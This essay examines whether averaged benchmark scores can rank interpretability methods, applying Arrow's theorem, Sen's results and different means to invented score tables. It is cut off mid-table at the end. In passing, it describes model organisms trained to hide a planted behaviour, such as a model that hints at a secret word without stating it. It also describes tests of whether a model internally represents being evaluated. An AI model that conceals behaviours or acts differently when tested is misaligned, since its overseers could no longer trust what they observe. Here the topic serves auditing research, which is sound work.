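# Can averaged benchmark scores reliably rank interpretability methods?

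## What is being ranked, and what does an average of scores measure?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network computes and why it behaves as it does. Developers choose a large language model's architecture, data and training objective, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Researchers have devised many methods for finding out. An interpretability method, in the broad sense, is any procedure that uses a model's internals, or its inputs and outputs, to explain or predict what it does. The model under study is called the target model.

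The choice of method matters in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used interpretability tools in its published safety reports to investigate, for example, whether a model internally represents that it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) observes that such reports usually hedge about how far to trust the tools, because nobody has an independent answer to compare the tools' results with. Anyone choosing a tool for this kind of work will look for a ranking, and papers often provide one by averaging scores over tasks, metrics and target models.

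### The main families of method

Most methods work on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next as it processes a text. White-box methods read or change activations, or use gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an input or an internal value changes. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs. An investigator edits a prompt and compares the replies, or reads the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

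Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, a score for its influence on the output. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each input, while others alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these scores show which inputs matter but not how the model processes them.

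A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property, but the model may not use that property.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises heavy use of the dictionary. The usual rationale, set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated concepts, so the dictionary entries should be easier to interpret than individual neurons.

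A steering vector is a direction in a model's activation space. Researchers commonly compute it as the mean activation on examples of one behaviour minus the mean on examples of its opposite. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs shifts its output towards the behaviour, so researchers use steering both to control a model and to test whether the direction affects its output.

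The logit lens takes the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into next-word predictions and applies it to an earlier layer's activations. This gives a list of the words the model would favour if its computation stopped there. The list can be misleading because early layers may hold information in a different format.

Circuit discovery is a search for the components and connections that carry out a particular task. Its basic operation is activation patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, in which a researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is", replaces one component's activations with those from "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

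Activation oracles are language models trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents them as general-purpose tools that don't need the task-specific tuning earlier techniques did. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the question as text and the activations at reserved placeholder positions.

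### How to score an explanation when nobody knows the right one

Interpretability methods produce outputs that have little in common, such as a heat map over words, a wiring diagram or an English sentence, and researchers usually don't know the true cause of the behaviour these outputs are meant to explain. They have found several ways to work around these problems.

One approach is to train a model to have a particular behaviour, and often to deny it, and then check whether a method reveals the behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism, though Sharkey and colleagues use the term more widely for any network that a field agrees to study in depth, as geneticists study the fruit fly. In one often reused case, the model gives hints about a secret word that it never states, and the method has to reveal the word. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with planted behaviours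 for *AuditBench*, which scores each tool by how often an AI investigator using it identifies the behaviour.

Planting a behaviour in a model can make it too easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues explain that one successful strategy for the secret-word model is to look at which concepts are active just as the model begins its reply and flag any that don't appear in the conversation. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training tends to be caused by something in the prompt, so there is no foreign concept to flag.

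Methods can be scored more reliably when the true circuit is known. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train a network to follow a circuit chosen in advance. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took the second approach for a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can compute a method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. However, these networks are less realistic, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on small toy models may favour methods that fail in settings that matter for safety.

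Another approach scores an explanation by the predictions it supports, without knowing the true cause. Karvonen and colleagues began with unexpected behaviours in real conversations. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. They turned many such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15 points. An AI predictor then judged each claim, from the transcript alone or with a white-box tool. The tool's score was the improvement over the transcript alone.

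Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (which produce a free-form description of an activation). None brought any improvement, although all three had helped investigators on model organisms. The result covers only tools that read activations. They had to exclude steering and patching, because a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment whose outcome it is supposed to predict.

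Proxy metrics need no right answer at all. They measure some property that a good explanation ought to have. For a sparse autoencoder, a common choice is loss recovery. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much of the model's performance survives:

loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with activations removed) / (original loss − loss with activations removed)

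If the original loss is 2.0, removing the activations raises it to 6.0, and the reconstruction gives 2.4, then loss recovery is (2.4 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9. Loss recovery is a useful check, but Barez and colleagues caution that an autoencoder can rebuild an activation well without capturing the model's computation. They also note that ranking methods is difficult because developers test sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behaviour they reproduce, and steering vectors on how far behaviour shifts, even though people use all three to steer models.

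### The score table and its row means

A comparison therefore also needs a setting and a metric. A setting is one combination of target model, task and conditions in which the methods compete. A metric is a rule that turns a method's output in a setting into a score. The choice of metric can change the score even when the output stays the same. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. Its AUROC, computed from the strength of its preference for "Yes" over "No", was 0.83.

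We write s(i, j) for the score of method i in setting j. These scores form the score table, which has a row for each method and a column for each setting. If a study uses several metrics, the columns can also represent metrics. In the invented example below, settings 1 and 2 are model organisms, settings 3 and 4 are ordinary models with behaviours that nobody planted, and every score is a share of correct answers.

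| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A method's row mean is the sum of its scores divided by the number of settings. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a score table into one overall ranking, and sorting by row means is about the simplest. It ranks A first, B second and C last. A has an average win over B, meaning that A has a higher mean score over the tested settings.

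The mean depends only on the total of a method's scores, not on which settings they came from. If A's four scores were in reverse order, so that it did well on natural behaviours and poorly on planted ones, its mean would still be 0.65. The mean also doesn't show that B scores the same on every setting. A's scores minus B's are +0.30, +0.20, −0.10 and −0.20. The average difference, +0.05, suggests that A is slightly better in general, but A leads by at least 0.20 on two settings and trails on the other two. On settings 3 and 4 alone, the ranking reverses, with C at 0.70, B at 0.60 and A at 0.45.

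### Three questions a ranking might answer

The mean is a fair summary of which method did best on these tests, once everyone has agreed on the columns and on how to average them. By that measure, A did best, subject to measurement noise.

An auditor with a new model, however, wants to know which method will do best on the next target. The row mean is a good estimate of that only if the tested settings represent future ones, as a random sample of voters represents an electorate. Benchmark settings are not a random sample. Researchers choose them largely because they can check the answer, whereas interpretability tools are most valuable where nobody can. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has this limitation, since anyone with access to the target model could run the edited prompt instead of using the tool. They defend the test as a proxy, arguing that failure on it is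 a bad sign for harder cases and that success may justify more trust, to the extent that the causes prompt edits can check overlap with those people want the tools to find. The argument is reasonable, but the size of that overlap is an empirical question that averaging over checkable settings cannot answer. In the invented table, if the next target resembles settings 3 and 4, an auditor who follows the row means will choose the worst of the three methods.

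Which method is best for one stated purpose depends on how the settings are weighted. A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight reflecting the importance of its setting, then adds the results. The weights sum to 1, and the plain mean gives each of the four settings a weight of 0.25. Suppose a user expects three quarters of the work to concern natural behaviours, and so gives settings 3 and 4 a weight of 0.375 each and settings 1 and 2 a weight of 0.125 each. A's average falls to 0.55, B's stays at 0.60 and C's rises to 0.625, which reverses the order of the methods even though their scores on each setting are unchanged.

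Different uses of interpretability methods call for different qualities. According to Barez and colleagues, monitoring a model in use calls for scalability and robustness, auditing calls for a high rate of detection on real cases, and steering calls for precision with little computation. An average gives no weight to a quality that has no column in the table, however much it matters to the user. Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and taking a plain mean amounts to claiming that every column matters equally.

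Current benchmarks combine their results in different ways. Bauer and colleagues merge eleven evaluations of activation oracles into a single score, adjusted for guessing, which rose from 0.244 to 0.435 under their improved training recipe. An appendix gives the score for each task. Their separate hallucination score averages four of the eleven evaluations. Sheshadri and colleagues report each tool's overall success rate and break it down by how they trained the target models. Mueller and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for methods that locate circuits and methods that locate individual concepts. They also split the usual measure of a circuit's quality into two metrics because researchers had been using it for two different goals. Barez and colleagues depart most from a single score, asking researchers to report five things side by side: whether a method credits the right components,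 how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable its findings are, whether the components it identifies really cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the result.

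## What does Arrow's theorem rule out, and does it apply to averages?

Ranking methods by their mean scores is only one aggregation rule, and benchmark designers have no agreed reason to prefer it to the others. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics and political philosophy, has studied a very similar problem for more than two centuries: how to combine voters' rankings of candidates into one collective ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure that uses only rankings can meet all of a short list of modest-looking requirements. The theorem does not cover a mean of raw scores, which also uses the sizes of the gaps between methods. However, using those gaps requires an assumption that many interpretability metrics do not support.

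### Methods as candidates, metrics as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats the evaluation of AI agents as an election, so an evaluation has the known properties of the voting rule it uses. The same approach works for interpretability, with the methods as candidates and each metric as a voter whose ballot ranks them from best score to worst. Tasks can also be voters, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow*.

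Turning scores into ballots discards the size of the differences between methods. In the earlier table of four settings, settings 1 and 2 both give the ballot A, B, C, while settings 3 and 4 both give C, B, A. Each method beats each of the others in exactly two settings, so the ballots alone support only a three-way tie. A has the highest row mean because its leads in settings 1 and 2 are larger than its deficits in settings 3 and 4.

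The most obvious voting rule is pairwise majority, which ranks one method above another if it scores higher on more metrics. The table below uses invented scores to show how this can fail. Detection is the share of planted behaviours that a method finds, stability is the correlation between its findings on repeated runs, and prediction is the share of interventions on the target model whose effect it predicts correctly.

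| Method | Detection | Stability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The three ballots are A, B, C for detection, B, C, A for stability, and C, A, B for prediction. A beats B on detection and prediction, B beats C on detection and stability, and C beats A on stability and prediction. Majority voting therefore puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so it produces no ranking. Whichever method a user picks, another beats it on two of the three metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

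Averaging each method's ranks avoids cycles, because every method gets a single number. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, which awards points for each place on a ballot. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it gives the same rankings as mean win rate, a common rule in language-model benchmarks. In the table above, the methods tie under this rule, because each comes first, second and third once.

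Average rank has a different weakness, which is that adding a method to the comparison can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three metrics out of five, so A has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. Somebody then adds a method C, which comes last on those three metrics and falls between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now ranks above A, although neither method's scores have changed.

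| | Order on metrics 1 to 3 | Order on metrics 4 and 5 | Average ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | A 1.4, B 1.6 |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | B 1.6, A 1.8, C 2.6 |

C is worse than B on every metric, but it beats A on metrics 4 and 5. Adding C therefore moves A down one place on each of those metrics and leaves B's places unchanged. B now wins, even though neither A's scores nor B's have changed. An author who wants B to come first could choose weak baselines that produce this result. Borda reportedly said he had intended his count for honest people, after critics objected that voters could manipulate it by misreporting their preferences.

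### The theorem and why it holds

Arrow did not examine voting rules one at a time. He wrote down properties that a good rule might have and asked which rules have them all. In the language of benchmarks, a rule takes a list of rankings of the same methods, one ranking per metric and with ties allowed, and returns an overall comparison of the methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

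- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible list of rankings. For three methods there are 13 rankings, counting ties, so with three metrics the rule must handle 13³ = 2,197 lists.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if one method is strictly above another on every metric, it is strictly above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if two lists agree, metric by metric, on the order of two methods, then the overall order of those two methods is the same for both lists.
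- Non-dictatorship: there is no single metric whose strict preferences always carry over to the overall ranking, whatever the other metrics show.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more methods and any finite number of metrics greater than one. With only two methods, simple majority rule satisfies them all.

Strictly, the independence condition holds the set of methods fixed and varies the rankings. Average rank fails this version too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one ballot ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B has 11 points and A has 10. If B drops to last on the first ballot, it has 9 points and A overtakes it, though the order of A and B hasn't changed on any ballot. In a benchmark, this could happen if the developers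 of C and D tuned their methods until both outscored B on one metric.

A proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) starts with a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that it has a dictator.

If a method B comes either first or last on every metric, it must also come first or last overall. Otherwise there would be two other methods, A and C, with A at least level with B overall and B at least level with C. Now suppose C moves above A on every metric while B stays where it is. This doesn't change how B compares with A or C on any metric, so by independence A is still at least level with B overall, and B with C. A is therefore at least level with C. But C now beats A on every metric, so weak Pareto puts C strictly above A, which is a contradiction.

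Next, suppose B is last on every metric, so weak Pareto makes it last overall. We then move B from last to first on one metric at a time. Once B is first on every metric, it must be first overall, so one of these changes must move it off the bottom of the overall ranking. Let M be the metric where this happens. B cannot land in the middle, so the change on M moves it straight to the top.

M determines the overall order of A and C. Suppose A beats C on M, however the other metrics rank them. By independence, we can move B without changing the overall order of A and C, so we put B first on the metrics that moved before M, last on those still to move, and between A and C on M itself. Each metric now orders A and B as it did just before the jump, when B was last overall, so A is above B overall. Each metric orders B and C as it did just after the jump, when B was first overall, so B is above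 C overall. Hence A is above C overall.

The same reasoning covers every pair that leaves out B. For the pair A and B, we repeat the argument with C as the moving method. This gives a metric that dictates the order of A and B. That metric must be M, because moving B on M alone changed the overall order of A and B. M is therefore a dictator over every pair.

More sophisticated voting rules cannot avoid this. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* compares four of them: Kemeny-Young, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze. All four choose the candidate that beats every other in pairwise votes, if there is one. They also return a ranking when the majorities form a cycle, so by Arrow's theorem they must sometimes violate independence. With ranked pairs and Schulze, however, adding near-copies of a candidate does not change the result for the others. That would be useful in interpretability,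 where papers often enter several variants of one method.

### Why a mean of raw scores escapes

Every step of the proof uses the order of the methods on each metric, and none uses the distance between them. A mean depends on those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* restates Arrow's conditions for numerical inputs, and the mean of raw scores meets all of them. Any full table of scores has row means, and numbers cannot form a cycle. A method that scores higher on every metric has a higher mean. No metric is a dictator, because large enough gaps elsewhere can outweigh a lead on it. As for independence, the difference between two methods is

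mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/n) × Σⱼ [s(A, j) − s(B, j)]

where n is the number of metrics, and no third method's score appears in it. In the table that produced a majority cycle, the means are 0.70 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.63 for A, a perfectly good ranking. This independence belongs to raw scores only. If researchers first rescale each metric so that the best method in the table gets 1 and the worst gets 0, a newcomer can stretch the scale and change the order of two others.

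The mean does violate Arrow's original condition, since two tables can have the same winner on every metric but different winners on the mean. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the gaps between scores contain information worth using.

Arrow left such information out on purpose. His voters were people, and he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen later studied what happens when such information is included. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) explains that Arrow's impossibility remains even if each person's welfare is measured on a precise numerical scale, but that it can be avoided if one person's welfare can be compared with another's.

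Even if the gaps between scores on each metric are meaningful, the metrics may have no common unit. In that case, multiplying one metric's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes only the scale, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. An acceptable rule must therefore rank the methods the same way before and after the change. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can do this and also meet Arrow's other conditions, so reporting scores to three decimal places does not avoid the problem.

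The mean fails the test in the cyclic table. Stability there is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, but another team might rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result. A's stability becomes 0.65, B's 0.95 and C's 0.80. The new means are 0.75 for A, 0.73 for C and 0.72 for B, so the ranking has completely reversed even though the methods' performance hasn't changed.

If the metrics share a unit, any legitimate change of scale must multiply all of them by the same number. It may also add a different constant to each metric, since this shifts every method's mean by the same amount. Neither change affects the ranking by means, and the mean meets all of Arrow's conditions. Classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, fits into Sen's framework in this way.

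Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's result. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is more critical and argues that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. For example, a sum of welfare does not reflect how unequally people share it, just as a mean score does not reflect how unevenly a method performs.

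### When is a point on one metric worth a point on another?

The assumption of a common unit is most credible when every column records the same kind of success. In *AuditBench*, for instance, a tool's total over the target models is the number of planted behaviours it found, and each counts equally, whichever model it is in. People may disagree about whether missing a dangerous behaviour is worse than missing a harmless quirk, but they can state that disagreement openly as a choice of weights.

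The assumption that scores are comparable is less credible when the columns use one type of score for different tasks. Bauer and colleagues adjust for guessing, which gives chance performance the same meaning on every task, but a tenth of the distance from guessing to perfection may still be trivial on one task and valuable on another. Welfare economists face the same difficulty when they compare people. One proposal sets each person's scale by their most and least preferred outcomes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would equate the satisfaction of someone happy with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar.

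No natural rule converts a gain on one metric into a gain on another when they measure different properties, such as reconstruction, stability and computing time. Even within one metric, equal gaps may not be equally valuable. Raising a sparse autoencoder's loss recovery from 0.90 to 0.95 removes half of the remaining damage to the model's performance, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 removes under 6 per cent. Gaps between human ratings of how understandable an explanation is are even harder to compare. Gordienko and colleagues give interpretability itself as an example of a criterion that provides an order but no meaningful scale of differences. A benchmark that averages over several metrics and several target models needs scores that are comparable across both.

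None of this requires an exact exchange rate, however. Sen observes that we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to match up everyone's utilities precisely. Partial comparability of this sort is often enough for a decision. In the cyclic table, let one point of stability, on its original scale, be worth w points of detection or prediction. The totals are then:

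- A: 1.60 + 0.30w
- B: 1.20 + 0.90w
- C: 1.40 + 0.60w

All three methods tie when w is 2/3. B ranks first when w is higher, and A ranks first when it is lower. A user who is sure that a point of stability matters at least as much as a point on either of the other two can choose B without knowing the exact value of w. A user who doesn't know whether w is closer to 0.3 or 1.5 has no basis for ranking the methods by their means.

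Ranking methods by their lowest score meets Arrow's conditions if levels are comparable, so that 0.60 is equally good on every metric. It does not require a common unit. On the original scales this rule puts C first, so each of the three methods wins under some defensible reading of the same results. Researchers could also rank methods by their median grade, which meets the conditions if the number of metrics is odd and grades such as "unreliable", "usable" and "reliable" mean the same thing on every metric. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grading. However, setting thresholds that give a grade the same meaning on two unlike metrics is hardly easier than agreeing on an exchange rate between them.

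### Rankings with enough structure for a majority vote

Designers who cannot defend an exchange rate can keep using rankings alone and give up unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule handle every conceivable list of rankings. One possible reason to drop this requirement draws on the philosopher Susan Hurley, who argued about moral values that a criterion can rank given options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind. The same seems true of a metric applied to fixed methods and fixed data. But designers usually pick a rule before they know the scores and keep using it as new methods arrive. Related theorems, published in 1976 by Parks and, independently, by Kemp and Ng, also show that an impossibility arises within a single list if the rule must treat any two pairs of methods with the same pattern of wins alike. A more promising approach is to ask which lists of rankings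 are likely to occur.

The classic restriction is to single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the methods can be arranged along one line so that, on every metric, they get steadily worse as one moves away from the single best method in either direction. Sparse autoencoders that differ only in how heavily training penalises using many dictionary entries might fit this pattern. The heaviest penalty would give the sparsest descriptions, the lightest would give the best reconstruction, and a measure of practical usefulness might peak somewhere between. There is no obvious way to arrange a probe, a steering vector and an activation oracle along such a line.

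With three methods and no ties, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one method never comes last. In a Condorcet cycle, each method comes last once, so no arrangement of the three makes the rankings single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) confirms in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting always gives a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, whose peak has as many other peaks on one side as on the other. Even without these conditions, majority voting satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and it has no dictator as long as the permitted rankings are varied enough. With an even number of metrics, majority voting may not give a ranking. For example, if the ballots are C, A, B and B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet C beats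 A on both ballots. Designers can prevent this by adding one fixed ballot as a tie-breaker.

Black's guarantee does not extend to average rank. In the five-metric example, adding C reversed the order of A and B by average rank, even though the rankings are single-peaked with the methods in the order A, B, C along the line. Majority voting ranks A above B by three metrics to two, with or without C.

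### What Gordienko and colleagues found on a real benchmark

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles, flips and single-peaked rankings in HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. The language models are the candidates here.

They found a majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and output length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair of the original models. In world history, adding a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The added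 model was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on time and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

However, when they combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations (41 per cent) gave single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects. This is compatible with the cycles they found, even though single-peaked rankings rule out cycles, because a subject counted if it had even one cycle among about 30,000 possibilities. Those possibilities paired every trio of metrics from a list of six with every trio of models that had complete data. The figure of 44 concerns average rank, and single-peaked rankings don't prevent the problem counted there.

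The single-peakedness tests mostly used small sets of models. Of the 83 sets, 35 had only three models, and three random rankings of three models are single-peaked 78 per cent of the time. On individual subjects with three metrics, the share of single-peaked cases fell from 93 per cent with three models to 23 per cent with nine, although random rankings of nine models would almost never be single-peaked.

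The list of metrics was different too. Four of the six in the single-peakedness tests were near-identical ways of scoring accuracy, and the others were time and length. The mix matters a great deal, as the results for sets of three metrics show:

| Metrics in the set | Single-peaked | Majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
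| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The majority ranking in the middle row is coherent largely because it is a ranking by accuracy. The two accuracy metrics nearly always agree, so they form a majority against any third metric. A designer could make almost any benchmark coherent by including a favourite metric twice. Coherence alone is therefore no evidence that a ranking gives each quality appropriate weight.

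Single-peaked rankings are also sufficient but not necessary for a coherent majority vote. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and test time on 80 OpenML datasets. The rankings were never single-peaked, but majority voting still gave a full ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21, one classifier beat every other, although the rest formed a cycle. They recommend checking the majority result directly when the structural tests fail. If there is no full ranking, a benchmark can report a method that beats all the others. If no method does, it can report the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside the group, and let users choose within it according to their priorities. Reporting this group shortened the list for 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets. They also advise testing how far the outcome depends on the particular questions. When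 they resampled the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every rival in 87 per cent of samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76 per cent.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on an interpretability benchmark. It could be done without new experiments, using a table of every method's score on every metric. Gordienko and colleagues found structure less often when the metrics agreed less and when there were more candidates. Interpretability metrics can conflict sharply, and the properties that Barez and colleagues want reported side by side are deliberately different. A comparison of many methods on such metrics would probably resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top row, though cycles might still be rare among the three or four methods a particular user is considering.

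## Can the averaging formula itself decide the winner?

A designer who uses the sizes of scores, not just their order, still has to choose how to average them. Most benchmarks use the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The invented example below uses new scores for the same detection and prediction metrics.

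| Method | Detection | Prediction | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.554 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.616 |

For A, the geometric mean is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.600 and the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/0.90 + 1/0.40) = 0.554. A wins on the arithmetic mean, but B wins on the other two. All three formulas meet the version of Arrow's conditions for numerical scores, so those conditions cannot determine the winner.

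### What each formula assumes about trade-offs

Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one metric offsets a point lost on another, however high or low the scores are. Switching from A to B loses 0.20 on detection and gains 0.15 on prediction, so it lowers the mean.

The geometric mean depends on proportional changes. Switching from A to B cuts detection by 22 per cent but raises prediction by 37.5 per cent. The product of the two ratios is 0.778 × 1.375 = 1.07, and its square root is about 1.03, so B is about 3 per cent ahead. Starting from A's scores, a small gain in prediction raises the geometric mean 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 times as much as an equal gain in detection. The harmonic mean squares that ratio, to about 5.

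The penalty for uneven scores becomes extreme when one score is near zero. With scores of 1.00 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.505, the geometric mean 0.10 and the harmonic mean 0.02. Zero has no reciprocal, so designers usually set the harmonic mean to zero, the value it approaches, when any score is zero. A method that is perfect on nine metrics and scores zero on the tenth then ties with one that scores zero on all ten. The geometric mean is also zero when any score is zero, but it stays higher than the harmonic mean as a score approaches zero.

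Treating one zero as total failure makes sense when every metric is necessary for the same job. A steering vector that introduces the intended topic but turns the text into gibberish is useless. AxBench, a benchmark that covers steering methods, uses a harmonic mean. Treating a zero this way makes much less sense when each score comes from a different target model, because a method that finds nothing in one of ten models may still be the best choice for the other nine.

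The geometric mean has an advantage for metrics that have a meaningful zero but no common unit. Multiplying one of these metrics by a constant multiplies every method's mean by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. Sen's impossibility result does not apply to these metrics, because it concerned metrics with both an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Without a meaningful zero, the advantage disappears. If the scores in the example were correlations, and another team rescaled both metrics from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, the geometric means would become 0.815 for A and 0.812 for B. The winner would change from B to A, while the arithmetic mean would favour A on both scales.

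### How much the formula matters in practice

SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that tests how well coding agents speed up real programs, ranks agents by a harmonic mean. An agent's score on each of the 498 tasks is its speed-up divided by an expert's, with a minimum of 0.001. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals, while a task at the minimum adds 1,000. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight in each of eight agents' scores. A single task carried a third of the weight in the top-ranked agent's score.

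They then raised the minimum from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one severe failure could count for at most twice as much as a task on which the agent matched the expert. Six of the eight agents changed rank, 8 of the 28 pairs reversed, and the leader fell to third. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the right value, and they accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe failures. But a reader of the official leaderboard would probably take it as a summary of 498 tasks, when about ten of them determine most of the ranking.

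In two other benchmarks, the formula hardly affects the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how language models handle long texts, uses a harmonic mean of three category scores. Replacing it with an arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models more than three places, and the rank correlation was at least 0.995. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares ways of prompting models on moral questions, and its top three prompting methods were the same under four formulas.

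These results are only partly reassuring. All three means agree whenever one candidate is better on every metric, so they can disagree only about pairs in which each candidate is better on at least one. Few such pairs occur among language models, because those that are good at one kind of long-text task tend to be good at the others. There would be more among interpretability methods that trade one quality for another. The winner can also change while the correlation between rankings stays high. In a list of 26, seven separate swaps between neighbours, including a swap of the top two, would still leave a correlation just above 0.995.

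### How a third method can change the winner

The metric whose scores vary most has the most influence on an arithmetic mean. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the energy that models use on seven benchmarks. In the sum of the raw figures, a coding benchmark accounted for 27 to 36 per cent of the variation between configurations, and an instruction-following benchmark for only 3 to 7 per cent. With a geometric mean, each benchmark accounted for 9 to 20 per cent, much closer to an equal share, but the ranking barely changed.

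A common alternative is to rescale each metric by its observed range:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If A and B are the only methods, each gets a 1 and a 0, and they tie at 0.50. Adding a third method, C, that scores 0.10 on detection and 0.50 on prediction breaks the tie. Detection scores now run from 0.10 to 0.90, so B's 0.70 becomes 0.75 instead of 0. Prediction scores still run from 0.40 to 0.55, so A still gets 0 and B still gets 1. B's average rises to 0.875, while A's stays at 0.50.

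Suppose C is replaced with a method D that scores 0.85 on detection and 0.00 on prediction. Detection scores now run from 0.70 to 0.90, so A gets a 1 and B gets a 0. Prediction scores run from 0.00 to 0.55, so A's 0.40 becomes 0.727 and B's 0.55 becomes 1. A wins with an average of 0.864 to B's 0.50.

| Third method | A's lead on detection, rescaled | B's lead on prediction, rescaled | Mean for A | Mean for B |
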